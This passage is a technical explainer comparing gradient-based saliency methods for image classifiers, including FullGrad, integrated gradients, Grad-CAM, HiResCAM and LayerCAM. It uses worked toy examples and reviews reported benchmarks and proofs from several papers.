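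With a single pixel, for example, the heatmap is one number. If that number is the gradient, it is 3 for both $3x + 1$ and $3x + 2$, whose outputs differ at every $x$. Using $w + b$ instead separates these two functions but gives 4 for both $3x + 1$ and $2x + 2$, whose outputs at $x = 2$ are 7 and 6. Strictly, the counting step also assumes that the heatmap varies continuously with the parameters, because otherwise it could pack two real numbers into one by interleaving their digits, though no practical heatmap does this.

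Integrated gradients, another explanation method, satisfies a form of completeness but not weak dependence. It averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black picture, to the actual picture, then multiplies by the difference between the two. The results add up to the change in the score from the baseline to the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret test it on a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns 10 and 6 to the two inputs at (4, 4), but 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5). It ranks $x_2$ higher at the second point even though $x_1$ has three times the effect of $x_2$ at both points.

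Another reviewer objected that this function is not continuous, unlike a ReLU network. The example also works with a continuous function:

$$x_1 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) + 3x_2 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1).$$

This matches the original in both regions and gives the same attributions. The values 2.5 and 3.5 correctly divide the score's rise from 0 to 6, most of which happened while $x_2$ had the larger effect. The reversal is misleading only if the values are used to predict the effect of a small change at the current input.

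### An exact decomposition of the score

FullGrad's underlying decomposition avoids the impossibility result because it has more than $D$ terms, one for each input and one for each bias.

The derivation uses a property called positive homogeneity: for any positive $k$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(kz) = k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the picture by $k$ multiplies every activation by $k$, and so the score too. In a network with biases, this works only if the biases are multiplied as well:

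$$f(kx;\, kb) = k\, f(x;\, b).$$

Here $b$ stands for all the biases in the network. Differentiating both sides with respect to $k$ and setting $k = 1$ gives

$$\sum_d x_d \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d} + \sum_m b_m \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_m} = f(x;\, b).$$

The score therefore exactly equals the sum of each input times its gradient plus the sum of each bias times its gradient. Srinivas and Fleuret call a bias times its gradient a bias-gradient. The equation holds everywhere except at the boundaries between linear regions, where the gradient is undefined. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed to three earlier papers that had already treated biases as extra inputs. Srinivas and Fleuret's 2019 paper builds an attribution method on this idea and extends it to other kinds of layer.

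Take a network with one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3x - 2) + 1.$$

At $x = 1$ the ReLU is on and the score is 3. The gradient with respect to $x$ is 6, so the input contributes 6. The bias of −2 has a gradient of 2 and contributes −4, and the final bias of 1 has a gradient of 1 and contributes 1. The total is 6 − 4 + 1 = 3, which equals the score. At $x = 1.1$, the input's gradient and both bias-gradients are unchanged, which is weak dependence, and the total of 6.6 − 4 + 1 = 3.6 still equals the score.

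The drawback of weak dependence appears at $x = 2/3$, where the ReLU switches on. The three terms are 0, 0 and 1 just below this point, and about 4, −4 and 1 just above it. The explanation changes sharply even though the score stays close to 1. One reviewer gave this kind of jump as a reason to doubt that weak dependence is desirable.

The decomposition also covers saturation, where the score has levelled off and the input gradient is zero. Srinivas and Fleuret use the function $f(x) = a - \mathrm{ReLU}(b - x)$ with $a = b = 1$. At $x = 2$ the ReLU is off, so the score is 1 and its gradient with respect to $x$ is zero. Input times gradient therefore accounts for none of the score, while the full decomposition assigns 1 to $a$ and 0 to $b$. These values add up to the score but give no information about the input. In an image classifier, a final bias like $a$ isn't tied to any location, so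 a heatmap could not show it.

### Biases hidden in other layers

Many networks contain batch normalization, a step that rescales each channel using a mean and standard deviation stored during training. With a stored mean of 10, a standard deviation of 4, a learned scale of 2 and a learned shift of 1, an input $z$ becomes

$$2 \cdot \frac{z - 10}{4} + 1 = 0.5z - 4.$$

The software lists a bias of 1, but the step adds −4, because the stored mean contributes −5. Srinivas and Fleuret call such contributions implicit biases. They found that implicit biases are often much larger than explicit ones in practical networks, so leaving them out can ruin the decomposition. Idiap's *Full-Gradient Saliency Maps*, the reference code for the paper, automatically checks that the terms add up to the output.

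Smooth activation functions also have implicit biases. Near any value $z$, such a function $\sigma$ resembles its tangent line:

$$\sigma(z) = \sigma'(z)\, z + b_\sigma.$$

At $z = 1$, Swish outputs 0.731 and its gradient times its input is 0.928, so its implicit bias is 0.731 − 0.928 = −0.197. ReLU's implicit bias is always zero. Swish's implicit bias changes with $z$, and a Swish network has no linear regions in which an explanation could stay constant.

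Srinivas and Fleuret define anything the input gradient doesn't account for as an implicit bias. Completeness then holds for any network by definition, but it becomes less informative as the implicit bias grows.

### From the decomposition to a heatmap

A convolutional filter adds the same bias in every cell of its feature map, but the gradient usually differs from cell to cell. Multiplying the bias by each cell's gradient therefore gives a grid, which can be drawn over the picture. If $b_{lk}$ is the bias of channel $k$ in layer $l$ and $z^{lk}$ is that channel's output before the ReLU, the FullGrad heatmap is

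$$S(x) = \psi\left(x \odot \nabla_x f\right) + \sum_l \sum_k \psi\left( b_{lk} \frac{\partial f}{\partial z^{lk}} \right).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication cell by cell, and $\psi$ stands for the three post-processing operations in the first three rows of the table.

| Step | What it does | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | Makes every cell positive or zero | Whether the cell raised or lowered the score |
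| Rescaling | Stretches each map to run from 0 to 1 | The map's size relative to other maps |
| Upsampling | Enlarges each map to the size of the picture by bilinear interpolation | The map's original total, since each cell now covers many pixels |
| Summing | Adds the maps from all convolutional layers | Which layer or channel a bright spot came from |

Taking absolute values makes the heatmap inexact. In the one-input example, the terms 6, −4 and 1 become 6, 4 and 1, which add up to 11 instead of 3. The heatmap also omits the biases of fully connected layers because they have no position in the image. Srinivas and Fleuret state that the heatmap is an approximation and that only the full set of terms satisfies completeness.

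Suppose a layer has two channels with these bias-gradients on a 2×2 grid:

$$\begin{pmatrix} -40 & 0 \\ 10 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0.04 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Taking absolute values and rescaling each channel separately turns these into (1, 0, 0.25, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0.25). The channels add up to 2 and 0 in the top row and 0.25 in both bottom cells. The brightest cell lowered the score by almost 40. The two bottom cells are equally bright, although one raised the score by 10 and the other by 0.01.

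Rescaling both channels by their shared maximum of 40 would give about 1 and 0 in the top row and 0.25 and 0.0003 in the bottom row. The sign is still missing, but the relative sizes are right. The published formula places $\psi$ inside the sum over channels, so each channel is rescaled separately. However, Srinivas and Fleuret mention "layer-wise post-processing" in their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, and the description of their code refers to layerwise maps. Both suggest one range for a whole layer. Users of FullGrad code should check whether it takes the minimum and maximum over one channel or over all of them.

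Rescaling each channel separately removes the biases from the heatmap. A bias is constant within a channel, so it multiplies every cell by the same number, and rescaling cancels that number. A bias of 0.001 and a bias of −50 give the same map. The heatmap then depends only on the absolute gradients at each layer, with every channel rescaled to the same range and weighted equally. If each layer has a single range instead, the biases still determine how much each channel counts relative to the others in that layer.

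keras_explainable, an independent library for TensorFlow, rescales each channel separately. It then averages the channels in a layer, whereas the formula adds them, and this changes the balance between layers. In VGG-16, six of the thirteen convolutional layers have 512 channels each. With separate rescaling, those six layers supply 73% of all the channel maps in the formula's sum, compared with 46% of the convolutional total when each layer counts equally.

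A NeurIPS reviewer also asked whether the explanation would change if batch normalization were merged into the preceding convolution, a common step that leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The exact total would not change, but the heatmap can. Suppose a convolution with a bias of 8 feeds the normalization step above, which computes $0.5z - 4$. If $g$ is the gradient after normalization in a given cell, the two bias-gradients there are $4g$ and $-4g$. Taking absolute values stops them from cancelling, so the channel adds two bright maps to the heatmap. After merging, the single bias is 0.5 × 8 − 4 = 0, and the channel adds nothing.

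Keeping the signs avoids this cancellation problem but creates another. One reviewer used the function $y = 10 - \mathrm{ReLU}(b - x)$, in which a higher $x$ raises $y$ and a higher $b$ lowers it. With $b = 5$ and $x = 2$, the terms are 2 for $x$, −5 for $b$ and 10 for the constant. If the terms for $x$ and $b$ fall on the same spot in a heatmap, they add up to −3, as if $x$ lowered $y$.

### How much class information survives

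FullGrad maps can be less class-discriminative than Grad-CAM maps. Grad-CAM's final ReLU removes evidence against the class, while FullGrad takes absolute values, so evidence against the class looks as bright as evidence for it. FullGrad also includes the early layers, which *CAMERAS* describes as insensitive to class.

In a classifier with two classes, FullGrad maps made from probabilities are identical for both classes, because the two probabilities have exactly opposite gradients and FullGrad takes absolute values. Maps made from logits can differ, because the gradients of the two logits need not be opposites.

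One of the reviewers asked for a test of class sensitivity, noting that Guided Backpropagation had produced attractive maps that failed such a test. Srinivas and Fleuret responded with a digit-flipping experiment on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They tried to turn an 8 into a 3 by removing the pixels that a map marked as evidence for 8 and against 3. The map's score is the resulting change in the log-odds between the two digits, and higher is better.

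They also tested the same methods on MNIST by removing the 70% of pixels that each map ranked lowest and measuring the fractional change in the network's output. If a map is good, removing these pixels should make little difference to the output, so a smaller change is better. Both FullGrad versions in the table skip the rescaling step.

| Map | Digit flipping (higher is better) | Output change, 70% removed (lower is better) |
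|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.41 | 0.98 |
| Pixel gradient | 11.92 | 0.52 |
| Integrated gradients | 10.81 | 0.004 |
| FullGrad with absolute values | 8.26 | 0.08 |
| FullGrad with signs kept | 12.93 | 0.34 |

Srinivas and Fleuret told the reviewers that FullGrad is "indeed class sensitive". The signed version's results support this, though its lead over the pixel gradient is small compared with standard deviations of about 18. The version with absolute values did worse than the pixel gradient, and the standard heatmap also takes absolute values. Anyone who wants to know why a network chose one class over another should therefore keep the signs.

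The absolute values helped in the removal test, where only the size of an effect matters. Integrated gradients did best, probably because MNIST pictures have a black background. With a black baseline, the method gives black pixels a value of exactly zero. The lowest-ranked pixels are therefore already black, and "removing" them by painting them black changes nothing.

Srinivas and Fleuret recommend choosing the post-processing that suits the evaluation most relevant to the application. This is sensible if the evaluation is chosen first, but trying several versions of the post-processing and reporting the best result would overstate how well the method works.

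### Removing the least important pixels, and retraining

The main ImageNet test used a VGG-16 with batch normalization. Srinivas and Fleuret replaced the lowest-ranked pixels in each image with black and measured the fractional change in the output for the network's most confident class. Replacing the pixels that FullGrad ranked lowest changed the output less than replacing those chosen by Grad-CAM, pixel gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients or random selection.

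Similar tests usually remove the highest-ranked pixels, but this leaves scattered black dots, which create artificial edges that disturb the network wherever they are. When Srinivas and Fleuret removed the top 1% of pixels according to integrated gradients, the output changed by 15% on average. Removing a random 1% changed it by 14%, so this version of the test barely distinguished integrated gradients from chance. When they removed the bottom 1% instead, integrated gradients changed the output by only 3.6%, compared with the same 14% for random pixels.

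One reviewer pointed out that removing unimportant pixels also creates artificial edges. Srinivas and Fleuret agreed, but replied that a good map should find pixels whose removal makes little difference despite the edges. This means a map can also score better by placing its lowest values in smooth, connected areas of background, where black patches create fewer edges. A map can also identify the background correctly but rank the parts of the object badly. A fixed map that always gives the centre the highest values would be a useful control, because random removal is an easy baseline to beat.

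In the second test, remove and retrain (ROAR), the researchers removed the pixels ranked most important from every picture in CIFAR-100, a set of 32×32 photographs in 100 classes, then trained a new network on the altered pictures. If the highest-ranked pixels contained the crucial evidence, the new network should be less accurate. The artificial edges are familiar to this network because it has learned from pictures with missing pixels.

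Srinivas and Fleuret used a nine-layer VGG network and averaged the results over three runs. FullGrad reduced accuracy more than Grad-CAM, pixel gradients, integrated gradients and a squared version of SmoothGrad. They warn that the new network can learn to use features that the original ignored. It can also use the positions of the missing pixels as clues, since a bicycle-shaped hole still suggests a bicycle. These clues probably lower the scores of maps that follow an object's outline, as FullGrad's tend to do, so they are unlikely to explain FullGrad's lead.

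However, a map that covers the whole object has an advantage even if the original network used only part of it, because removing the whole object leaves the new network with little to learn from. The small pictures may also have put Grad-CAM at a disadvantage. If this network shrinks its input 16-fold, as VGG-16 does before its last convolutional layers, the Grad-CAM map has only four cells and cannot rank individual pixels well.

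Both tests favour FullGrad, but both used VGG networks, and a reviewer asked for at least one other architecture.

### Later comparisons

*Visualizing Uncertainty* (Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) compared FullGrad with integrated gradients and SHAP, a method that estimates each pixel's contribution using game theory. The networks tested output a "belief" for each class and a measure of uncertainty. The researchers removed pixels from most to least important according to each map, then in the opposite order, and measured how much the belief in the true class fell. The table shows the difference between the two average falls. A larger difference means the map separates important pixels from unimportant ones better.

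| Dataset | FullGrad | Integrated gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Alzheimer's brain scans | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

FullGrad did best on four datasets and far worse on the brain scans, where Jeong and colleagues blame a shortage of usable pictures in one class. They report averages over all five datasets of 0.44 for FullGrad and 0.33 for each of the other methods, but those figures fit only the first four datasets. Averaging all five rows gives 0.38, 0.40 and 0.38, so FullGrad has no overall advantage.

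It is also unclear which method they tested. Their description of FullGrad includes averaging the gradients in the final convolutional layer, weighting its feature maps and applying a ReLU, which are Grad-CAM's steps. Adding the same function to every logit changes the gradients but not the probabilities. FullGrad's completeness does not solve this problem, because the decomposition then adds up to the changed logit. They chose FullGrad partly because they believe it does. They also normalize each map before using it, so the maps no longer add up to the score.

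Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) proved in *LibraGrad* that the decomposition is exact for convolutional networks with ReLUs, skip connections and batch normalization, but not for transformers, which multiply and divide quantities that both depend on the input. By the scaling argument, if two factors each double when the inputs and biases double, their product quadruples, and the terms add up to twice the true value. If one is divided by the other, the result doesn't change, and the terms add up to zero. Layer normalization causes a similar loss because it divides each token by its own standard deviation.

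Across seven transformers, the sum of the FullGrad terms differed from the output by 11.0 on average. Mehri and colleagues reduced this error to 0.0 by changing only the backward pass, mainly to treat attention weights and the divisors in layer normalization as constants. They then tested two extended methods, GradCAM+ and FullGrad+. FullGrad+ also adds each layer's activations multiplied by their gradients, so its heatmap differs from the 2019 FullGrad heatmap. Higher is better for both the deletion score, which measures how quickly predictions fail as the most important parts of the picture are removed, and the segmentation score, which measures overlap with labelled objects.

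| Method | Deletion, ordinary gradients | Deletion, corrected | Segmentation, ordinary gradients | Segmentation, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM+ | 39.8 | 46.7 | 49.0 | 56.5 |
| FullGrad+ | 40.6 | 64.2 | 43.4 | 67.9 |

A random map scored 25.4 on deletion and 38.3 on segmentation. With ordinary gradients, FullGrad+ did only slightly better than the random map on deletion and worse on segmentation. It did clearly better only after the correction, so standard FullGrad code is a poor choice for transformers.

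Leaving the bias terms out of the corrected FullGrad+ lowered its scores by only 0.2% to 0.4% on one of the transformers. FullGrad+ still has its activation terms when the biases are removed, so this does not prove that biases are unimportant in the original method. Idiap's code includes a "Simple FullGrad" that omits the biases and sums only the gradient maps, but it does not give an exact decomposition.

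Neither of these later studies compares the original FullGrad heatmap with Grad-CAM on a convolutional network, so the evidence for that comparison still comes mainly from the two 2019 tests.

### Cost compared with Grad-CAM

FullGrad needs one forward pass and one complete backward pass, while Grad-CAM can stop its backward pass at the chosen layer. keras_explainable gets the gradients for the input and all layers from a single call. Integrated gradients is much slower. Mehri and colleagues, for example, used 50 steps for each picture.

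The larger difference is in memory. For a 224×224 picture, VGG-16's thirteen convolutional layers produce about 13.5 million gradient values, 135 times as many as the last layer alone. At four bytes each, they take up 54 megabytes, which is manageable for one picture but adds up in large batches. Enlarging all 4,224 channel maps separately would be wasteful, because bilinear interpolation gives the same result if the software first sums the rescaled maps in each layer and then enlarges only that sum.

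## When averaging over a channel marks regions the model did not use

Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ reduce each channel's gradients to one weight and multiply the whole feature map by it. Each channel therefore adds its entire spatial pattern to the heatmap, even in cells where the gradient is zero or has the opposite sign to the weight. FullGrad instead keeps a separate gradient for every cell of every layer.

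The four-cell example shows both errors. Its score is the sum of each activation times its own gradient, so every cell has an exact contribution:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 \times 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \times 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 6 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{while Grad-CAM gives} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Grad-CAM's peak at the bottom left is therefore false, and the heatmap omits the 6 points at the top right because the second channel has a gradient of −6 at the top left. The activation in that top-left cell is zero, so the −6 has no effect on the score, but it makes the whole channel's weight negative.

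Averaging can therefore omit regions the model used as well as mark regions it did not. In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) discuss a photograph where the Grad-CAM map for "potted plant" marked only the plant, although the network had also used other parts of the picture. They also found Grad-CAM maps that highlighted the wrong organ in chest CT scans.

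### Multiplying cell by cell

Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, leaves out the averaging. It multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

$$H^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \, A^k_{ij} \right).$$

In the four-cell example, this gives 8 and 6 in the top row and zeros in the bottom row, which are the exact contributions. It takes no more computation than Grad-CAM, because both methods need the same gradients.

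Draelos and Carin prove that the map is exact at the last convolutional layer of any network that ends in one fully connected layer. In such a network, the class score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a bias:

$$y^c = b^c + \sum_k \sum_{i,j} w^{kc}_{ij} A^k_{ij}.$$

Each activation has its own weight $w^{kc}_{ij}$, which equals the gradient of the score with respect to that activation. Before the final ReLU, a HiResCAM cell is therefore the sum of the terms that it adds to the score, and all the cells add up to the score minus the bias. A cell is positive only if it raised the score. Grad-CAM replaces the weights in each channel with their mean, which the network never uses.

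To measure the difference, Draelos and Carin trained two networks on PASCAL VOC 2012, which has 20 classes. For each class, they averaged the Euclidean distance between a method's map and the locations the network had used. HiResCAM's distance was zero for every class. Grad-CAM's ranged from 0.63 for "sofa" to 3.03 for "airplane" on one network, and from 0.70 for "potted plant" to 2.80 for "airplane" on the other.

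HiResCAM's zeros follow from the proof, since the locations the network used are by definition the HiResCAM map. Only Grad-CAM's distances are informative. If the pictures were 224 pixels wide, each map had 6×6 cells, and a distance of 3.03 would mean that a typical cell was off by about 0.5. A distance of 0.63 would mean about 0.1. If the maps also ran from 0 to 1, the error would be severe for airplanes and mild for sofas.

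These distances don't measure which map looks better. Grad-CAM's maps overlapped the labelled objects slightly more on average, and crowd workers mostly judged them larger and more focused on the object.

### Networks without the fault

Draelos and Carin altered the two networks in that experiment, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, by removing the global average pooling from each and adding a convolutional layer with 512 filters and one fully connected layer. They had to do this because the two methods give the same map on the standard versions.

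In the last convolutional layer of an ordinary ResNet, GoogLeNet or DenseNet, every cell in a channel has the same gradient, so averaging changes nothing. This is also why Grad-CAM agrees with CAM there. Grad-CAM maps from that layer therefore don't have the averaging fault, and switching to HiResCAM gains nothing. Maps from VGG-16 and from vision transformers that classify from the class token do have the fault, because the gradients in those networks generally differ from cell to cell.

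"The last layer" has to mean the grid that enters the pooling. In a ResNet's final block, an addition and a ReLU come after the last convolution. If software saves the output of that convolution instead, the gradient is zero wherever the later ReLU outputs zero, and the two methods can disagree. They can also disagree at any earlier block. Computing both maps at the chosen layer and comparing them before rescaling shows whether averaging changed the map for that picture and class.

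### How much the average discards

*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) quantifies what is lost by averaging the gradients over each channel. It arranges the gradients in a table $G$ with one row for each cell and one column for each channel. HiResCAM uses the whole table, while Grad-CAM replaces every row with the row of channel means, which amounts to assuming that a channel matters equally at every cell.

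Between these extremes lies a table of rank one, in which the rows keep the same proportions but can differ in size and sign. A standard technique called singular value decomposition finds the rank-one table closest to $G$. Grad-CAM's table also has rank one, so it can never be closer:

$$\lVert G - W_{\text{Grad-CAM}} \rVert \;\geq\; \lVert G - \hat{G}_1 \rVert.$$

Here $\hat{G}_1$ is the best rank-one table, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. The two sides are equal only if the strongest spatial pattern in the gradients has the same value at every position.

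In the four-cell example, the squared gradients add up to 16 + 36 + 4 = 56. Grad-CAM's table leaves a squared error of 48, or 86% of the total, while the best rank-one table leaves about 1.2, or 2%. Multiplying the best rank-one table by the activations gives a map with about 7.6 and 4.3 in the top row and zeros in the bottom row. The top row is close to the true values of 8 and 6.

The proof bounds the error a set of weights can make in predicting how small changes in the activations affect the score, but it does not show that Grad-CAM is worse for every change. If all four activations in the first channel rise by 0.01, the score rises by 0.04. Grad-CAM's weights give exactly that increase, while the best rank-one table gives about 0.03. Averaging is accurate for the channel as a whole but fails to show where in the picture the evidence lies.

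HiResCAM has no error by this measure, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer a rank-one table to it. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues instead support their method with localization tests, in which HiResCAM performed best among eight existing methods.

### XGrad-CAM and LayerCAM

XGrad-CAM still uses one weight per channel, but gives more influence to gradients in cells where the channel is active:

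$$\alpha_k^c = \sum_{i,j} \frac{A^k_{ij}}{\sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}} \, \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

*Axiom-based Grad-CAM* (2020) derives this weight from two requirements. Sensitivity means that removing a channel should change the score by that channel's total contribution to the map. Conservation means that the map's values should add up to the score.

In the four-cell example, the first channel's activations are 2 and 4, so its gradient of 4 counts for a third and the weight is 1.33. The second channel's weight is ¾ × 2 = 1.5, because the troublesome −6 falls on an activation of zero and drops out. The map is

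$$1.33 \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + 1.5 \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 2.67 & 4.5 \\ 5.33 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The cells add up to the score, 14, and the channel totals of 8 and 6 are also correct. But the peak is still at the bottom left. Both requirements concern only totals, so a map can meet them and still highlight the wrong place.

LayerCAM gives every cell its own weight, as HiResCAM does, but first sets negative gradients to zero. *Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition* (2022), which applies these methods to voice recordings, writes it as

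$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \right) A^k_{ij} \right).$$

The table compares the methods on the example. Its last column gives the share of each map's total that falls in the bottom row, which contributed nothing to the score.

| Method | Weight | Map (top row; bottom row) | Share in the bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Mean gradient of the channel | 2, 0; 4, 0 | 67% |
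| XGrad-CAM | Mean weighted by activation | 2.67, 4.5; 5.33, 1.5 | 49% |
| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted sum of positive gradients | 0.31, 0.60; 0.62, 0.20 | 47% |
| LayerCAM | Positive gradient of each cell | 8, 6; 0, 0 | 0% |
| HiResCAM | Gradient of each cell | 8, 6; 0, 0 | 0% |

LayerCAM and HiResCAM agree here only because the one negative gradient falls on an activation of zero. If that activation were 1, the second channel would subtract 6 points at the top left, and the score would be 8. HiResCAM would give 2 and 6 in the top row, while LayerCAM would still give 8 and 6. LayerCAM does not mark cells with zero gradients, but it can greatly overstate how much a cell contributed to the score.

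Jiang, Zhang and colleagues designed *LayerCAM* to locate objects more precisely, not to explain the model's score. They combine coarse and fine maps from several layers. Giving each location its own weight matters more at early layers, because channels there respond to edges anywhere in the picture.

### A network that cannot see the bottom of the picture

A toy example cannot show how often this fault matters in practice. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested for it in networks that cannot use one part of the image, so any heat there must be wrong.

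They began with a theorem about a small network before training. It has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, a ReLU, max pooling and one linear layer. The linear layer's weights are zero for the lower half of the grid, so apart from a narrow strip at the border, the lower half of the picture cannot affect the score. All other weights are random, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$. If there are more than 20 filters, the average Grad-CAM value in cell $(i,j)$ over all such random networks satisfies

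$$\mathbb{E}\left[ L_{ij} \right] \;\geq\; \frac{V - 20}{\sqrt{V}} \, \sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}} \; \frac{\tau^2}{hw} \, \lVert m \rVert.$$

The feature maps have $h \times w$ cells before pooling and $h' \times w'$ after it, and $\lVert m \rVert$ is the square root of the summed squared pixel values in the patch the filter covers. The right-hand side is positive for any patch that is not completely black, and it does not depend on whether the patch lies in the visible or the hidden half.

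Taimeskhanov and colleagues' conclusion that Grad-CAM highlights every part of the picture with some activity is true of the average over random networks, but not of each map. Reversing the sign of every weight in the linear layer gives an equally likely network and reverses the sign of every cell before the final ReLU. A given active cell is therefore positive in only half of the random networks. The average is above zero because the ReLU sets negative values to zero.

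The theorem also covers only untrained networks with a single linear layer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that one linear layer has been the usual design since ResNet. But a ResNet pools each channel before that layer, so it cannot exclude the lower half of the grid, and the fault does not arise at its last convolutional layer.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues removed the last max pooling from VGG-16 and masked the bottom 9 of the grid's 14 rows by fixing their weights in the first fully connected layer at zero. The five remaining rows have receptive fields that reach well down the picture, so only the bottom 54 of 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the picture, cannot affect the output. After training on ImageNet, the network's top prediction was correct for 66.5% of the validation pictures, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the mask. The researchers attribute the small loss to photographers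 placing their subjects near the centre.

They then built two sets of 100 pictures, each with one picture per animal class. In STACK-MIX, the top 170 pixel rows come from one ImageNet picture and the bottom 54 from another picture of the same class. The join is obvious, so they made a more natural set, STACK-GEN, with an image generator. They prompted it for one animal stacked on top of another of the same kind, then cropped the results so that one animal lay mostly in the blind strip.

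For each heatmap, they took the square root of the summed squared values in the blind strip and divided it by the same quantity for the whole map. The result is therefore not a simple share of the heat. A uniformly bright map would score 49 out of 100, and a single map that scores 22.7 has about 5% of its summed squared values in the strip.

| Method | How it sets its weights | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
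|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | Gradient of each cell | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | Network's response when the channel masks the picture | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | Drop in score when the channel is zero | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | Mean gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | Mean gradient weighted by activation | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted sum of positive gradients | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | Search for the mask that keeps the score highest | 32.7 | 32.0 |
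| Eigen-CAM | Main pattern in the activations, for no particular class | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Every method with one weight per channel put heat in the blind strip. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM use no gradients and did about as badly as Grad-CAM, so better estimates of a channel's importance do not solve the problem. A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position, so a channel that responds to the visible animal's fur also responds to the hidden animal's fur, and a single weight brightens both.

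Grad-CAM++ probably scored worse than Grad-CAM because it discards negative gradients. Its channel weights are almost never negative, so one channel can rarely cancel another's heat in the strip. The amount of heat in the strip also varied a lot between pictures, with a standard deviation of 13.4 for Grad-CAM on STACK-MIX.

The test is deliberately hard because it places a second animal of the same class in the part of the image the network cannot use. In ordinary pictures that part often contains only background, and few networks have weights of exactly zero for a whole region. The scores therefore show that the fault still occurs after training, but they do not estimate how much of a typical VGG-16 heatmap is wrong.

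The published table does not include FullGrad or LayerCAM, but both should be dark in the blind strip. LayerCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, which is zero there. FullGrad multiplies biases and pixels by gradients, and every cell centred on the strip has a zero gradient at every layer, because otherwise the pixels beneath it would affect the score.

### What HiResCAM does not guarantee

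HiResCAM's perfect score also follows from its formula. The mask makes the gradient zero in the bottom nine rows of the grid, and HiResCAM multiplies by that gradient. This multiplication also zeroes too much of the map. Once enlarged, the map is zero over the bottom 61% of the picture, although only 24% of the picture cannot affect the network's output. More than a third of the picture can therefore affect the output but never receives any heat.

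HiResCAM assigns each feature-map cell's contribution to the image patch beneath it, but the evidence may come from anywhere in the cell's receptive field. The proof that HiResCAM marks only locations the network used applies to feature-map cells and does not extend to pixels.

Draelos and Carin state that neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has this guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers, and that they know of no gradient-based method that has it for every architecture and layer. For sensitive uses, they recommend CAM on a network built for it, or HiResCAM on a network with one fully connected layer.

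The exact sum fails because of the biases in the later layers. As *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* shows for ReLU networks, the score equals the sum of each activation times its gradient, plus a term for every bias after the chosen layer. This is the full-gradient decomposition with the feature maps in place of the input. The bias terms have no location, so HiResCAM leaves them out, and this can change which cell looks most important. Suppose the layers after a two-cell grid compute

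$$y = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 - 3) + \mathrm{ReLU}(a_2),$$

with activations $a_1 = 4$ and $a_2 = 3$. The score is 2 + 3 = 5. The gradients are 2 and 1, so HiResCAM gives the cells 8 and 3, which add up to 11. The missing −6 is the bias of −3 times its gradient of 2. HiResCAM ranks the first cell far above the second, yet setting the first activation to zero lowers the score by 2, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 3.

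A gradient of zero can also mean that the score has levelled off. Take

$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a_1 - a_2)$$

with both activations equal to 1. The score is 1 and both gradients are zero, so the HiResCAM map is blank. Removing either activation changes nothing, because the other is enough, but removing both lowers the score to 0. A classifier might behave like this if a bird's beak or its wings would each settle the matter. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) makes the general point that gradients underestimate how sensitive the output is to the features in a picture, and combines Grad-CAM with integrated gradients to correct for it. In the masked network, a zero in the bottom rows is conclusive because the weights themselves are zero. In an ordinary VGG-16, a dark cell may have mattered.

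Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues argue that no choice of weights can show detail finer than one cell of the feature map's grid, and that adding earlier layers starts to help when the target covers fewer than about four cells. A 32-pixel lesion can fill four cells of VGG-16's 14×14 grid, but only one of a ResNet's 7×7 grid. In their tests, combining layers raised the pointing-game score by 21 points for the smallest objects and by 1 point for the largest.

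### Explaining one region or one detected object

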